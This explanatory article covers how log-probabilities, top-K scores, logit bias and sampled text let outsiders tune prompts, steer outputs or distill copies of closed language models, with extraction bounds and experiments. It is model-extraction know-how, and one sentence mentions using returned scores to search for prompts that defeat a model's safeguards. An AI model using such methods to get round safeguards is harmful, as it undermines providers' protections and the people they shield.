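# How much exposed log-probabilities and scores let outsiders fine-tune closed AI models

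## What a model's API returns and what fine-tuning from outside can mean

A closed model is an AI model whose weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, are kept private by the company that provides it. Everyone else uses the model through an API, an interface that lets their programs send it requests and receive its output. A language model's API returns text and sometimes numbers, such as the probability the model gave to each word it wrote. Providers differ in which numbers they return.

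Fine-tuning adapts a trained model to a narrower job by training it further, which changes its weights. Outsiders cannot change a closed model's weights, but they can look for a better prompt, adjust the model's choice of words while it writes, or train a separate model to imitate it. People sometimes loosely call all of these methods fine-tuning from outside, although they change different things and need different numbers from the API.

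### From logits to probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and the model chooses each one from a fixed vocabulary, which Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, put at tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Their tutorial follows a single step. The model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, h, and compares h with a stored list wᵢ for each token i. The comparison gives a raw score, the logit:

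zᵢ = wᵢ · h + cᵢ

where cᵢ is a learned constant for that token. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. A function with the name softmax turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 1.79, 1.10 and 0. Their exponentials are about 6, 3 and 1, which sum to 10, so the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The log-probabilities are the natural logarithms of these, −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. Each equals the logit minus 2.30, the logarithm of the sum. A full list of log-probabilities therefore preserves every difference between logits. It loses only any constant added to all of them, since adding 5 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged.

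A separate routine, the decoder, then picks the token. It can always take the most likely one, A, or it can draw at random according to the probabilities, in which case it picks A six times in ten. Before the softmax step, the logits are divided by a setting called temperature. A temperature of 2 flattens the probabilities to roughly 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. The chosen token is added to the text, and the computation starts again for the next position.

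### What the customer sees

With full-logit access, the customer gets all three scores, 1.79, 1.10 and 0, and a new set at every position. Even for Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with public weights, each set would contain 151,936 scores, one for every token in its vocabulary.

Top-K access returns only the K most likely tokens. With K = 2, the customer sees log-probabilities of −0.51 for A and −1.20 for B and converts them to probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3. The missing 0.1 is the hidden tail mass. In the toy vocabulary it can only belong to C, so the customer still knows the full distribution. With Qwen's vocabulary and K = 20, the tail mass is split among 151,916 tokens in unknown shares, and the customer knows only that none of them is more likely than the least likely token returned. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues,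 2026) distinguishes this case from a harder one, in which the API returns raw logits for the top K tokens. From raw logits for A and B, the customer can tell that A is twice as likely as B but not how much probability they have in total, so even the size of the tail is uncertain.

OpenAI's API reference page, *Create chat completion*, allows K up to 20 and notes that support for such settings varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. A response can also include the log-probability of the token the model wrote. If that token falls outside the top 20, the API returns the placeholder −9999.0 instead of the true value.

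Text-only access gives the customer "A", or on another try "B". If the service samples at a temperature of 1, the customer can estimate the probabilities by sending the same request many times, and A would come back about 60% of the time. But a hundred replies give that 0.6 only to within about 0.05, and a token with a probability of one in a million will almost certainly not appear among them. This makes estimating the distribution from text noisy and expensive. The text may also leave out the reasoning trace, the working a model writes before its final answer, which providers often hide or summarize.

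### Logit bias, embeddings, reward scores and training loss

The customer can also send a logit bias, a request setting that adds a number to the logits of chosen tokens before the decoder picks one. OpenAI accepts values from −100 to 100. The extremes effectively ban or force a token, while values between −1 and 1 only make it less or more likely. In the toy case, adding 1 to B's logit changes the probabilities to about 0.40, 0.54 and 0.07, so B overtakes A without any change to the weights. But the customer sets the bias once per request, so B gets the same boost at every position, including those where B makes no sense.

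An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Some providers sell embeddings as a separate output, mostly for search, clustering and classification. According to OpenAI's *Vector embeddings*, a small distance between two embeddings means that the texts are closely related. An embedding has no direct connection to the next token a chat model will write.

A reward score is a number from a model trained to rate how good a response is. The chip maker NVIDIA publishes several such models. Its *Reward Models* page describes one that returns separate scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In the page's example, a reply about what to see in Paris gets 1.62 for helpfulness and 3.31 for coherence. These numbers have no absolute meaning. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Reward*, which describes another model, states that a higher score means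 a better response only when both responses are to the same prompt.

The training loss measures how badly a model predicts a set of examples. *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (2025) gives the standard form, which is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the tokens in the training text. If the right next token is B, the toy model's loss at that position is 1.20; if it is A, the loss is 0.51. Some providers report the loss to customers who pay for fine-tuning. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* lists it for Gemini 2.0 Flash, both for the training examples and for a validation set that the customer may supply. A sample response in OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* has a validation loss of 0.134. If that is an average per token, the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 0.87. The loss therefore combines the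 log-probabilities for a whole batch of text into one number, but the customer chooses the text.

### Why returned numbers cannot change the weights

Ordinary fine-tuning starts from examples of prompts with the responses the model should have given. The trainer computes the loss on them, and then the gradient, which lists for every weight how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly. Each weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

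new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

Fine-tuning may take thousands of training steps. Google Cloud distinguishes full fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's parameters, from a cheaper kind that updates only a relatively small set of them.

An outsider who can see the three probabilities can do the first part of this calculation. If B is the right token, the gradient of the loss with respect to the three logits is the list of probabilities minus the list (0, 1, 0), that is (0.6, −0.7, 0.1). So A's logit should fall a good deal, C's should fall a little, and B's should rise. But turning "raise B's logit" into a change for each weight means working backwards through every layer, which requires the weights and the intermediate values, and the outputs described here include neither. Even an outsider who had the full gradient could not apply it. A request carries text and settings,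 and the model processes it with fixed weights. The API has no operation for changing those weights, however many scores it returns.

Some providers sell fine-tuning as a service and update the model's weights themselves. A customer of OpenAI's service uploads at least ten examples, OpenAI uses them to update the weights, and the customer gets the name of a new model to call through the API but never holds its weights. Google sells a similar service for Gemini, which offers training on example responses, pairs of better and worse responses, and reward scores between −1 and 1. This is fine-tuning in the full sense, but the provider decides which models and methods to offer and can close the service. OpenAI closed its self-serve platform to newcomers in May 2026 and will accept no new training jobs from existing customers after January 6, 2027.

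Google Cloud recommends tuning when prompts do not produce the expected result consistently enough, or when the task is too hard to describe in a prompt. A fair test of a substitute for these tuning services is therefore whether it does better than a careful prompt.

### Three substitutes

Searching for a better prompt changes only the input. The outsider tries a wording, measures the result, and keeps the changes that help. Returned scores let the outsider measure each change with far fewer requests. Suppose the wanted token is B, and a new wording raises its probability from 0.30 to 0.33. A customer with log-probabilities immediately sees the score rise from −1.20 to −1.11. A customer who gets only text sees mostly A under both wordings, and would need roughly 1,900 replies to each to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. Gradient estimation is a more systematic version of this search,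 in which the outsider uses changes in a score to infer how to change the input. The name can suggest training, but the method changes only the prompt. Any prompt found this way can draw only on abilities the model already has, and the customer has to send it, and usually pay for it, with every request.

Output steering changes the next-token probabilities from outside while the model writes. In its simplest form it multiplies each probability by a factor and rescales:

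new pᵢ ∝ pᵢ × exp(bᵢ)

A logit bias b of −0.69 for A, +0.69 for B and 0 for C changes the toy distribution from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). A model whose weights had been changed to prefer B at this point could produce the same probabilities, and in this sense steering can do what fine-tuning does. But a fine-tuned model shifts its probabilities differently in every context, so the outsider needs a new set of adjustments at each position and a way to choose them. One approach is to take them from a smaller model that the outsider has trained.

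Training a copy is called distillation, in which a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. The outsider computes gradients and changes the student's weights, while the teacher stays unchanged. Unlike a prompt or a steering scheme, the finished student runs without the provider, who cannot withdraw it. Its quality depends on both its own capacity and the teacher's outputs. The technique is ordinary, and OpenAI itself describes how customers can collect a large model's responses and use them to tune a smaller OpenAI model.

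### Measuring how close two distributions are

Steering and copying both aim at a target distribution, so judging them takes some measure of distance. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The total variation distance between the distributions (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3 + 0) = 0.3. The probability of any set of tokens differs by at most 0.3 between the two.

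Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, weighs ratios instead:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

For the same pair, KL(p‖q) is 0.6 × ln 2 − 0.3 × ln 2, or about 0.21 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). It equals the average extra loss from predicting with q when the tokens come from p. The order of the two distributions usually matters, though not in this mirrored example. The two measures can also disagree badly. Take q = (0.6, 0.4, 0), which a careless copier might assume after seeing only the top two tokens. The total variation from the original is 0.1, but KL(p‖q) is infinite because q assigns zero probability to a token that appears one time in ten. Any claim about how well top-K scores determine a model's distribution therefore depends a good deal on the measure used.

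A student model that learns from a teacher's scores also usually minimizes KL divergence. *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (2026) defines this loss for each token over the whole vocabulary. It also describes a variant that stores only the teacher's top-K probabilities in advance, so even researchers who have both models sometimes work with truncated scores. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) contrasts this soft distillation, which needs logits that many closed-model APIs do not expose, with hard distillation, which trains the student on the teacher's sampled text.

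If the teacher's text is sampled at a temperature of 1, the average loss of a student trained on it equals KL(p‖q) plus a constant, so with unlimited text, training on text and training on scores have the same target. At each position, though, scores give the student the full distribution (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), while text gives it a single draw, most often A. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) calls the full distribution a richer signal for this reason. How much it helps in practice has to be tested by experiment.

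| Substitute | What changes | Returned outputs it can use | With text-only access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for a better prompt | The input | Log-probabilities of a wanted answer, reward scores, a reported training loss | The outsider has to grade the replies |
| Steering the output | Next-token probabilities during writing | Full or top-K scores, often together with logit bias | No scores to adjust, only finished replies to choose among |
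| Training a copy | The weights of a separate student | Text, full or top-K scores; embeddings or reward scores if the teacher produces those | The student trains on sampled replies |

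## What the mathematics says scores reveal

Nie and colleagues worked out exactly how much a top-K response leaves uncertain by finding which next-token distributions fit a given response and how far apart two of them can be. Their result holds for any copying method and any amount of computing power, as long as the customer looks at a single position in a single text.

### The range of distributions that fit a response

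Start with a service that returns raw logits for the K likeliest tokens. Many distributions fit such a response, and the largest total variation distance between any two of them is

U = (V − K) exp(t) / (Z + (V − K) exp(t))

A response shows the logits of K tokens from a vocabulary of V, so V − K tokens are hidden. No hidden logit can exceed the lowest visible logit, t. Each hidden token therefore adds at most exp(t) to the softmax denominator, and all of them together add at most (V − K) exp(t). Z is the sum of the exponentials of the visible logits. If every hidden logit equaled t, the hidden tokens' share of the probability would be U = (V − K) exp(t) / (Z + (V − K) exp(t)). A customer who knows the vocabulary size can calculate U from one response.

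Suppose the vocabulary has ten tokens and the service shows two logits, 3 and 1. Their exponentials are 20.09 and 2.72, so Z is 22.80. The eight hidden tokens can add at most 8 × 2.72, or 21.75. Then

U = 21.75 / (22.80 + 21.75) ≈ 0.49

At one extreme, the eight hidden tokens have logits so low that they almost never appear, and the two visible tokens have probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. At the other, all eight hidden tokens tie with the second visible one, so the top token has a probability of 0.45 and each of the other nine has 0.06. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.49, and the customer cannot tell which is right.

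No two distributions that fit the visible logits can be further apart than U. The logits fix the ratio between the two visible tokens' probabilities at about 7.4 to 1, so two candidates can differ only in how much probability they give the hidden tokens and how they divide it among them. If one candidate gives the hidden tokens a total of a and another gives them b, the distance between the two is at most the larger of a and b, and neither total can exceed U.

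If the service instead returns normalized log-probabilities for the same two tokens, −0.173 and −2.173, the gap between them is still 2, but they correspond to probabilities of 0.841 and 0.114, so the hidden tail mass is 0.045. One candidate might give all of that to the fifth token and another might give it all to the eighth. Their distance is 0.045, the largest possible between two candidates that fit the scores. The width equals the tail mass whenever there are enough hidden tokens to hold the tail in two non-overlapping ways, which is almost always true of a real vocabulary. The drop in width from 0.49 to 0.045 comes entirely from learning one number, the softmax denominator.

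A customer who must choose one guess can hedge between the two extremes. In the raw-logit example, the best compromise gives the hidden tokens about 19% of the probability, and its KL divergence from the truth is 0.22 nats whichever extreme is correct. Nie and colleagues present this kind of calculation only as a lower bound, because a distribution between the extremes that concentrates its tail on a few tokens can be harder to guess. They leave the exact KL limit open for large values of U.

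### Why 0.908 and 0.176 describe the same model

Nie and colleagues measured both widths on a version of Qwen3-0.6B that they had fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. Over 3,200 positions with K = 20, U averaged 0.908 and the hidden tail mass averaged 0.176. Depending on which figure they saw, readers could conclude that a top-20 response leaves nine-tenths of the distribution unknown or that it determines more than four-fifths of it.

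Most of the difference comes from the size of the vocabulary. U allows for all 151,916 hidden tokens tying with the twentieth. If the twentieth token had only one ten-thousandth of the visible weight, hidden tokens tied with it would outweigh the whole visible list by 15 to 1, and U would be 0.94. For U to fall to one half, the twentieth token's share would have to be about seven in a million. Showing more tokens therefore lowers U slowly, and the average was still 0.809 at K = 100. For Llama-3.2-1B, which has a somewhat smaller vocabulary, U was 0.942 at K = 20.

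Real models do not produce ties among 150,000 tokens. Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026), in *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, sorted the logits at each position from highest to lowest, for ten small open models reading ten books. The sorted logits fell along nearly the same curve everywhere:

logit at rank r ≈ μ − α ln r

μ sets the overall level and α is the slope, which was about 1.4 to 1.7 in trained models. After softmax, the token at rank r has a probability proportional to r to the power −α. If a vocabulary of Qwen's size followed this curve exactly with a slope of 1.5, the tokens beyond the twentieth would hold about 17% of the probability, while U would be 0.999. The 17% is very close to the average that Nie and colleagues measured, but this is partly luck, because a slope of 1.4 would give 24%, a slope of 1.7 would give 8%, and the curve was fitted to the top 2,000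 ranks of other models. Still, the example shows that U's worst case is far from how trained models behave.

A customer could use such a regularity to fill in the tail. When Narashiman and colleagues kept the top 500 logits and replaced the rest with the fitted curve, the result was very close to the true distribution, with an average Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of KL divergence) of 0.008. But the curve gives the probability of the token at rank 3,000 without identifying the token, and someone copying the model needs both. The test also used 500 visible logits, 25 times what OpenAI's interface offers.

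Knowing which public model the closed one came from also narrows the range. Nie and colleagues calculate that if fine-tuning raised no hidden logit by more than 1, the average width at K = 20 falls from 0.908 to 0.492. If the limit is 5 instead, the width falls only to 0.752. However, an outsider cannot check either assumption on tokens whose scores are hidden. The researchers could check on their own model, and at 21% of positions at least one hidden logit had risen by more than 5.

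None of these widths measures skill. If a closed model always writes its most likely token, a service with K = 1 shows that token every time, so a copy could learn to write exactly the same text while U stayed close to 1. Conversely, a copy may match most of the probability at most positions and still get the one token wrong on which a calculation depends. Nie and colleagues found in their distillation experiments that closeness to the teacher's distribution and skill at the teacher's task often did not go together.

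### How scores on one text bear on another

The width U applies to each position separately. But a single set of weights produces the scores at every position, so what a customer learns at one position may narrow the range at another. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) looked for the relation between positions without examining the model's internals.

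The extended logit matrix is a very large table of a model's scores. Each row corresponds to a history, which is the beginning of a text. Each column corresponds to a future, which is a possible continuation, paired with one candidate for the token after it. If the history is "She parked the", the future is "car and locked the" and the candidate is "door", the cell holds the score of "door" after "She parked the car and locked the". The score is the candidate's log-probability minus the average log-probability of all tokens in the vocabulary.

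The rank of the table is the number of rows needed to build all the others as weighted sums. If the rank is 2, two numbers per history determine the model's scores after every continuation of that history. A customer who had the right two rows and could work out the two weights for a new history would know the rest of its row without querying the model. So a low rank means that scores on some texts largely determine scores on others. A language model's last layer already imposes a similar constraint on scores for the next token, but this implies nothing about longer continuations.

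The researchers built parts of this table for five open models from the OLMo, Llama, Mamba and Gemma families, with up to about 10,000 histories and as many futures. Because the full table would not fit in memory, they usually kept 50 candidate tokens for each future. They then computed the table's singular values, which measure how much of the table each successive pattern accounts for. In OLMo-7b, the i-th singular value fell roughly as i to the power −0.536, and most of the other exponents were also slightly above one half in magnitude.

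If the exponent is above one half, a fixed rank is enough for a given relative error however large the table grows, but below one half the required rank grows in proportion to the table. An untrained OLMo model had an exponent of 0.374, so the structure comes from training and not from the architecture. However, an exponent of 0.536 is only just above one half, and Golowich and colleagues note that the fitted exponents tend to drop slightly as the tables get larger. The full table, with every possible history, is far too large to check.

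They also used this structure to generate text. For a given prompt, they found weights that expressed it as a combination of unrelated texts, then wrote a 15-token continuation using only the model's scores on those texts. The result was closer to the model's own predictions than an earlier training checkpoint's predictions were. This worked to some extent even when the other texts were scrambled nonsense. But they had to query the model about the prompt itself to find the weights, so the experiment demonstrates a real relation between the rows more than a saving in queries.

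### What full logits allow in theory

A table with few independent rows should be learnable from a limited number of its rows. In the October paper, Golowich and colleagues proved this for models whose table has rank exactly d. Real models' tables have rank d only approximately, and in December Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) extended the proof to that case in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*. The learner can submit any text and receives the score of every token in the vocabulary. It produces a separate program that generates texts of a fixed length, with a distribution close to the original model's in total variation.

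In outline, the algorithm picks a set of basis histories and a set of test futures. It expresses each new history as a weighted sum of the basis histories and uses the sum to predict the next token's scores. It then samples continuations from the model and checks the predictions against the real scores. When a prediction fails, the algorithm adds the continuation that exposed the failure to the test futures and restarts. It restarts at most about d times for a table of rank d, because each failure adds a direction the learner had not yet covered and the table has only about d of them. Small errors in the weights can grow exponentially from token to token, so the algorithm prevents this by solving for the weights at all positions together and capping their size.

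The number of queries is polynomial in the length of the text, the rank, the vocabulary size and the inverse of the permitted error, but it can still be very large. In the bound the researchers prove, it grows with the thirteenth power of the text's length, which contributes a factor of 10²⁶ for a text of 100 tokens. An actual run might need far fewer queries, since bounds of this kind are rarely tight, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

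A more serious gap is that the theorem does not cover OLMo2-1b, the model Golowich and colleagues measured. Its guarantee holds only if a table of rank d matches the model's scores with an average error below about d to the power −9.5. In their measurements, the error fell roughly as d to the power −0.1. Leaving constants aside, at a rank of 100 the theorem requires an error of 10⁻¹⁹, while the measured trend gives 0.63. At the measured rate, halving the error takes about a thousand times the rank. They acknowledge this gap and ask whether a better proof could close it.

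A simplified version of the algorithm learned enough from TinyStories-8M, a tiny model that writes children's stories, for its copy to produce readable sentences at a rank of 4,000. One was about a baby bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper". This is encouraging, but far short of copying a commercial model.

The theorem also assumes that the learner sees every score at every step, which is more access than a top-20 service gives. Its measure of success is an average over the texts the model tends to write, so a copy can do well on it while lacking a specialized skill that the provider may care about most. If only one text in 10,000 draws on that skill, a copy could fail completely on all of those texts and add at most 0.0001 to the total variation distance.

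### What sampling costs instead

Golowich and colleagues gave their learner scores because text alone can be a very poor substitute in the worst case. Their example is noisy parity, in which a model writes a random string of zeros and ones and then one last bit. This bit usually records whether a secret subset of the earlier positions contains an odd number of ones, but occasionally the model flips it. The table for this model has a rank of only 2, because all that matters about the beginning of a string is whether the secret positions so far contain an odd or even number of ones. Yet a learner who sees only finished strings has to find the secret subset despite the flipped bits. Cryptographers assume that no efficient algorithm can do this, and some encryption schemes rest on that assumption.

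The learner in the puzzle fails because it has to take whatever strings arrive, but customers with text-only access choose their own prompts. A customer who can set the string can change one bit at a time, ask for the last bit repeatedly, and see which changes reverse the usual answer. This finds the secret subset quickly without any scores. In December 2025, Golowich and colleagues left open whether chosen prompts and sampled tokens are enough to learn every model of low logit rank efficiently.

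The price of replacing a single score with samples is easier to state. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.3, which a service with log-probabilities reveals in one response. If a customer with text only estimates it from n replies, the standard error is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / n)

A standard error of 0.01 requires n = 0.21 / 0.0001, or 2,100 samples, and half that error requires 8,400. The same samples also measure the other common tokens at that position, but each of the many positions in a text needs its own 2,100 samples.

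Rarer tokens require more samples. Estimating a probability of 0.001 to within 10% takes about 100,000 samples, and a probability of one in a million takes about 100 million. Methods that use whole rows of logits need the values for rare tokens, because a weighted sum of logits can make a token likely even if it was rare after every basis history. Golowich and colleagues show that their algorithm can use samples instead of logits, but the number of samples grows exponentially with the range of the logits. If the scores in the table run from −10 to 10 and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the algorithm needs on the order of 5 × 10¹³ samples per position, before any factor for accuracy. A high enough sampling temperature would remove the exponential factor by pulling the logits closer together, if the service allowed one.

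*Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains* (Zhao and Zhu, 2023) compares three levels of access to a teacher model. A student uses n examples to try to match the teacher's distribution over A possible answers to each of S questions. The table gives the smallest worst-case error, in total variation, that any student can achieve, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Its last column applies this to 1,000 questions with ten possible answers each.

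| What each example contains | Error after n examples | Examples for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| A sampled answer | √(S × A / n) | 100 million |
| A sampled answer and its probability | S × A / n | 1 million |
| The probabilities of all answers | S / n | 100,000 |

A student that sees all the teacher's probabilities for a question learns them exactly from one example, so its only errors are on questions it has not seen. If it sees only the probability of the sampled answer, it must see each answer once to learn that answer's probability exactly. This is similar to using a service that returns the log-probability of each token it writes. If the student sees only the sampled answers, it must keep estimating the probabilities from how often each answer appears. These are worst cases. Zhao and Zhu show that samples alone can work almost as well as full probabilities if the teacher nearly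 always gives the same answer to a question.

Zhao and Zhu also found that a student can misuse the probability supplied with each sampled answer. An obvious approach is to weight each answer's loss by its probability. But likely answers already turn up more often, so this counts their likelihood twice, and the student learns the square of the teacher's distribution, rescaled to sum to 1. A teacher with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would produce a student with about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, however many examples it saw. Training on the samples alone would eventually have recovered the teacher's distribution. Zhao and Zhu fix this with a different loss.

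The student in this analysis learns each question separately, without using what it learned from the others. A neural network applies what it learns from one prompt to similar ones, so it can need far fewer examples at every level of access. The ratios between the table's rows may therefore not hold for a neural network.

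## Experiments on improving prompts by following a returned score

A customer can improve a prompt for a closed model just by checking whether each change raises or lowers a score, without reconstructing the model's next-token distribution. Researchers have tried this on language models since 2022, although several of the experiments relied on inputs that commercial APIs do not accept.

### The two-point formula

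Gradient estimation treats the model as a function f that takes a list of numbers, θ, and returns a score. The outsider picks a direction z, moves all the numbers a small step c along it and records the score, then does the same in the opposite direction. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *ZIP*, give the standard formula. When every entry of z is 1 or −1, it is

estimate = z × [f(θ + cz) − f(θ − cz)] / 2c

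The function f(x, y) = x² + 3y has gradient (2, 3) at the point (1, 1). With c = 0.1 and the direction (1, 1), the two scores are f(1.1, 1.1) = 4.51 and f(0.9, 0.9) = 3.51. Their difference divided by 0.2 gives a slope of 5, and multiplying the direction by that slope gives the estimate (5, 5). With the direction (1, −1), the scores are 3.91 and 4.11, the slope is −1, and the estimate is (−1, 1). Neither estimate is close to the true gradient, but their average is exactly (2, 3).

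A pair of queries yields only one number, the slope along one direction. The first estimate was wrong because it attributed the whole slope of 5 to each of x and y. For d tuned quantities and random directions of this kind, the squared error of a single estimate averages d − 1 times the squared length of the true gradient. Averaging over N directions divides that by N. With 500 quantities, it takes about 500 pairs of queries to reduce the error to the size of the gradient. An optimizer can make progress with noisier estimates, but it has to take more, smaller steps.

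Park and colleagues tuned prompts of 1, 8 and 64 tokens for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, once with true gradients and once with estimated ones. Going from 1 token to 8 helped with true gradients, but with estimated gradients each increase made training slower and the result worse. To address this, they described an eight-token prompt with only 417 adjustable numbers, which gave about 6% better accuracy than the best rival method with a limit of 5,000 queries per task.

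How well this approach works does not depend only on the number of quantities being adjusted. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023) describes MeZO, a method that estimates gradients for a language model's own weights, which can number in the billions. MeZO performed about as well as ordinary fine-tuning on a number of tasks and used a twelfth of the memory on a 13-billion-parameter model, but it needed many more training steps. It also worked only when the training examples came with a suitable prompt, which probably left the model less to learn. Outsiders cannot use MeZO on a closed model because it has to change the weights.

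### What image classifiers showed in 2017 and 2018

Researchers first used gradient estimation on closed models to test whether someone who saw only an image classifier's output could alter a photo slightly so that the classifier mislabeled it. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) worked with images of 268,203 numbers each. Estimating one full gradient would have taken two queries per number, or 536,406 in total, so they updated small groups of numbers instead.

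A year later, *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) compared three levels of access. The median successful attempt took 11,550 queries with the scores of all classes, 49,624 with only the top of the score list, and about 2.7 million with labels alone. Hiding the scores therefore made the search take more than 200 times as many queries, but it still succeeded 90% of the time.

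These ratios do not carry over to language models directly. An image can be changed in small steps, such as making a pixel one percent brighter, but there are no such steps between one word and another. Researchers have worked around this by tuning either the numbers into which a model converts words or the probabilities with which a program picks words. Some researchers have also used returned scores to look for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards.

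### Tuning vectors that an API will not take

Before a language model processes a prompt, it converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A continuous prompt consists of vectors that need not match any real token, so an optimizer can adjust them by arbitrarily small amounts.

Sun, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service*, tuned such a prompt for RoBERTa-large, an open model that fills in missing words. The prompt had 51,200 numbers (50 vectors of 1,024 each), which was too many to tune from scores, so they tuned 500 numbers and used a fixed random matrix to map them to all 51,200. In each round, an evolutionary search tried 20 candidates, computed a loss for each from the logits of the label words (such as "great" and "bad" for film reviews), and drew the next 20 from around the best.

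On seven classification tasks with 16 training examples per class, the average score rose from 62.6 with a handwritten prompt to 73.0 with a tuned one. Nearly two-thirds of that gain came from a single task with 14 topic labels, where the handwritten prompt scored 41 and the tuned one 88. On a paraphrase task, the tuned prompt did worse than the handwritten one. Fine-tuning the whole model averaged 78.9. Sun and colleagues write that their method beat fine-tuning, but it beat that average, with a score of 83.9, only when they started three of the tasks from a prompt they had already trained on a large public dataset.

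The budget was 8,000 calls, and each call scored the entire training set, which had 32 texts for a task with two labels and 224 for the task with 14. A service that handles one text per request would therefore have to process between 256,000 and 1.8 million requests.

Commercial services such as GPT-3's take text, so they would not accept the vectors that Black-Box Tuning has to submit, as Diao, Huang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Black-Box Prompt Learning for Pre-trained Language Models*. Its successor, BBTv2, needs even more access because it inserts tuned vectors at every layer of the model, as *Derivative-Free Optimization for Low-Rank Adaptation in Large Language Models* (2024) explains. More recent work has the same problem. *Stochastic Subspace Descent Accelerated via Bi-fidelity Line Search* (2025) justifies score-only tuning by noting that many commercial APIs return only predictions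 or losses, but it tunes a prompt vector of 768 numbers, which a text API cannot accept. Park and colleagues' method for CLIP also needs to insert vectors.

InstructZero, as described in *Deploying AI for Signal Processing education* (2025), keeps the tuned vector on the customer's side. An open model turns this short vector and a few examples into a written instruction, and the closed model receives only the instruction. The customer grades the closed model's answers, and a statistical model uses the results so far to suggest the next vector. The grade can be the share of correct answers, so the method works with text-only access.

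### Tuning text with a commercial service's scores

Diao and colleagues ran their method on OpenAI's GPT-3 service. For each of 50 positions in the prompt, they kept a list of about 100 candidate words or phrases, with a probability for each. They drew several prompts from these lists, measured GPT-3's loss on the training examples under each one, and raised the probabilities of the words in prompts with a below-average loss. This too is gradient estimation, applied to the probabilities of picking words because the words themselves cannot change by small amounts.

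Diao and colleagues limited the search to 8,000 API calls and tested it on 11 classification tasks with few training examples. Averaged over four sizes of GPT-3, the tuned prompts scored about 8 points higher than handwritten ones and about 4 points higher than prompts containing worked examples. With Davinci, the largest model, the average score was 44.0 for handwritten prompts, 49.8 with worked examples, 55.0 after tuning and 57.2 for OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. The API bill was about $160 for the tuned prompts and $423 for fine-tuning. On Babbage, the second-smallest model, the tuned prompts beat fine-tuning by 2.3 points, which Diao and colleagues attributed to fine-tuning overfitting the few examples.

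This result is the most direct evidence that an outsider with scores can get much of the benefit of fine-tuning from a real commercial service. But the handwritten prompts were easy to beat. On one yes-or-no task, Davinci scored 28% with the handwritten prompt, well below the 50% expected from guessing, and fixing that failure accounts for 2.6 of the 11 points gained. The tuned prompts were also mostly strings of unrelated common words, so nobody could tell from reading them why they worked.

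Restricting the search to real words did not lower accuracy. Diao and colleagues also ran the comparison on RoBERTa-large, where their text prompts averaged 45.8 and Black-Box Tuning's vectors averaged 43.1. *RLPrompt* (2022), which trains a small network to choose prompt tokens one at a time to maximize a reward, averaged 43.3. Full fine-tuning scored higher than all three, at 51.5.

Classification suits this approach because the right answer is a single word, whose probability may well appear in a top-K response. Longer answers are harder to score this way. *PMPO* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) scores a prompt by the loss on a complete known answer, including worked solutions to mathematics problems. It blanks out parts of the prompt to find which raise or lower the loss, has a language model rewrite the prompt using the hardest examples, and keeps the version with the lowest loss. On 23 difficult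 reasoning tasks, Qwen2.5-14B averaged 75.2% with a prompt to reason step by step and 80.6% with the tuned prompts. The best rival, an evolutionary method that does not use log-probabilities, reached 78.0%. On school mathematics problems, the gap to the best rivals was only 0.1 points.

A commercial API would accept these prompts but would not return the scores the search needs, because closed services typically give log-probabilities only for tokens the model itself has written. To score a supplied answer of 100 tokens, a customer would have to send about 100 requests, which Zhao and colleagues advise against because of the cost and delay. They instead ran the search on the open model Qwen2.5-32B and then gave the tuned prompts to GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o. All three improved on the one task tested, a puzzle about following directions.

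### Searching with written feedback

Other recent optimizers don't use log-probabilities. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) runs the current prompt on a few tasks and collects the model's written work, the grade and any comments from the grader, such as a compiler's error messages. A language model uses these to identify what went wrong and rewrite the prompt. If the new version does better on the same tasks, it joins a pool of candidates. The pool keeps every prompt that is the best on at least one validation task, even if its average score is poor, so that the search does not get stuck refining a single idea.

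Everything in this loop is text, so any commercial API will accept it. With GPT-4.1 Mini, a closed model from OpenAI, the average score over six tasks rose from 53.0 to 65.2. The tasks included competition mathematics, following detailed instructions and answering questions that require several documents. Scores on the multi-document questions improved most, from 38 to 69. But the starting prompts were very plain. For one step of the multi-document task, the starting prompt only named the input and output fields, while the tuned version was about a page of advice. A careful person could have written some of that advice, so the gain over a good handwritten prompt would be smaller than 12 points.

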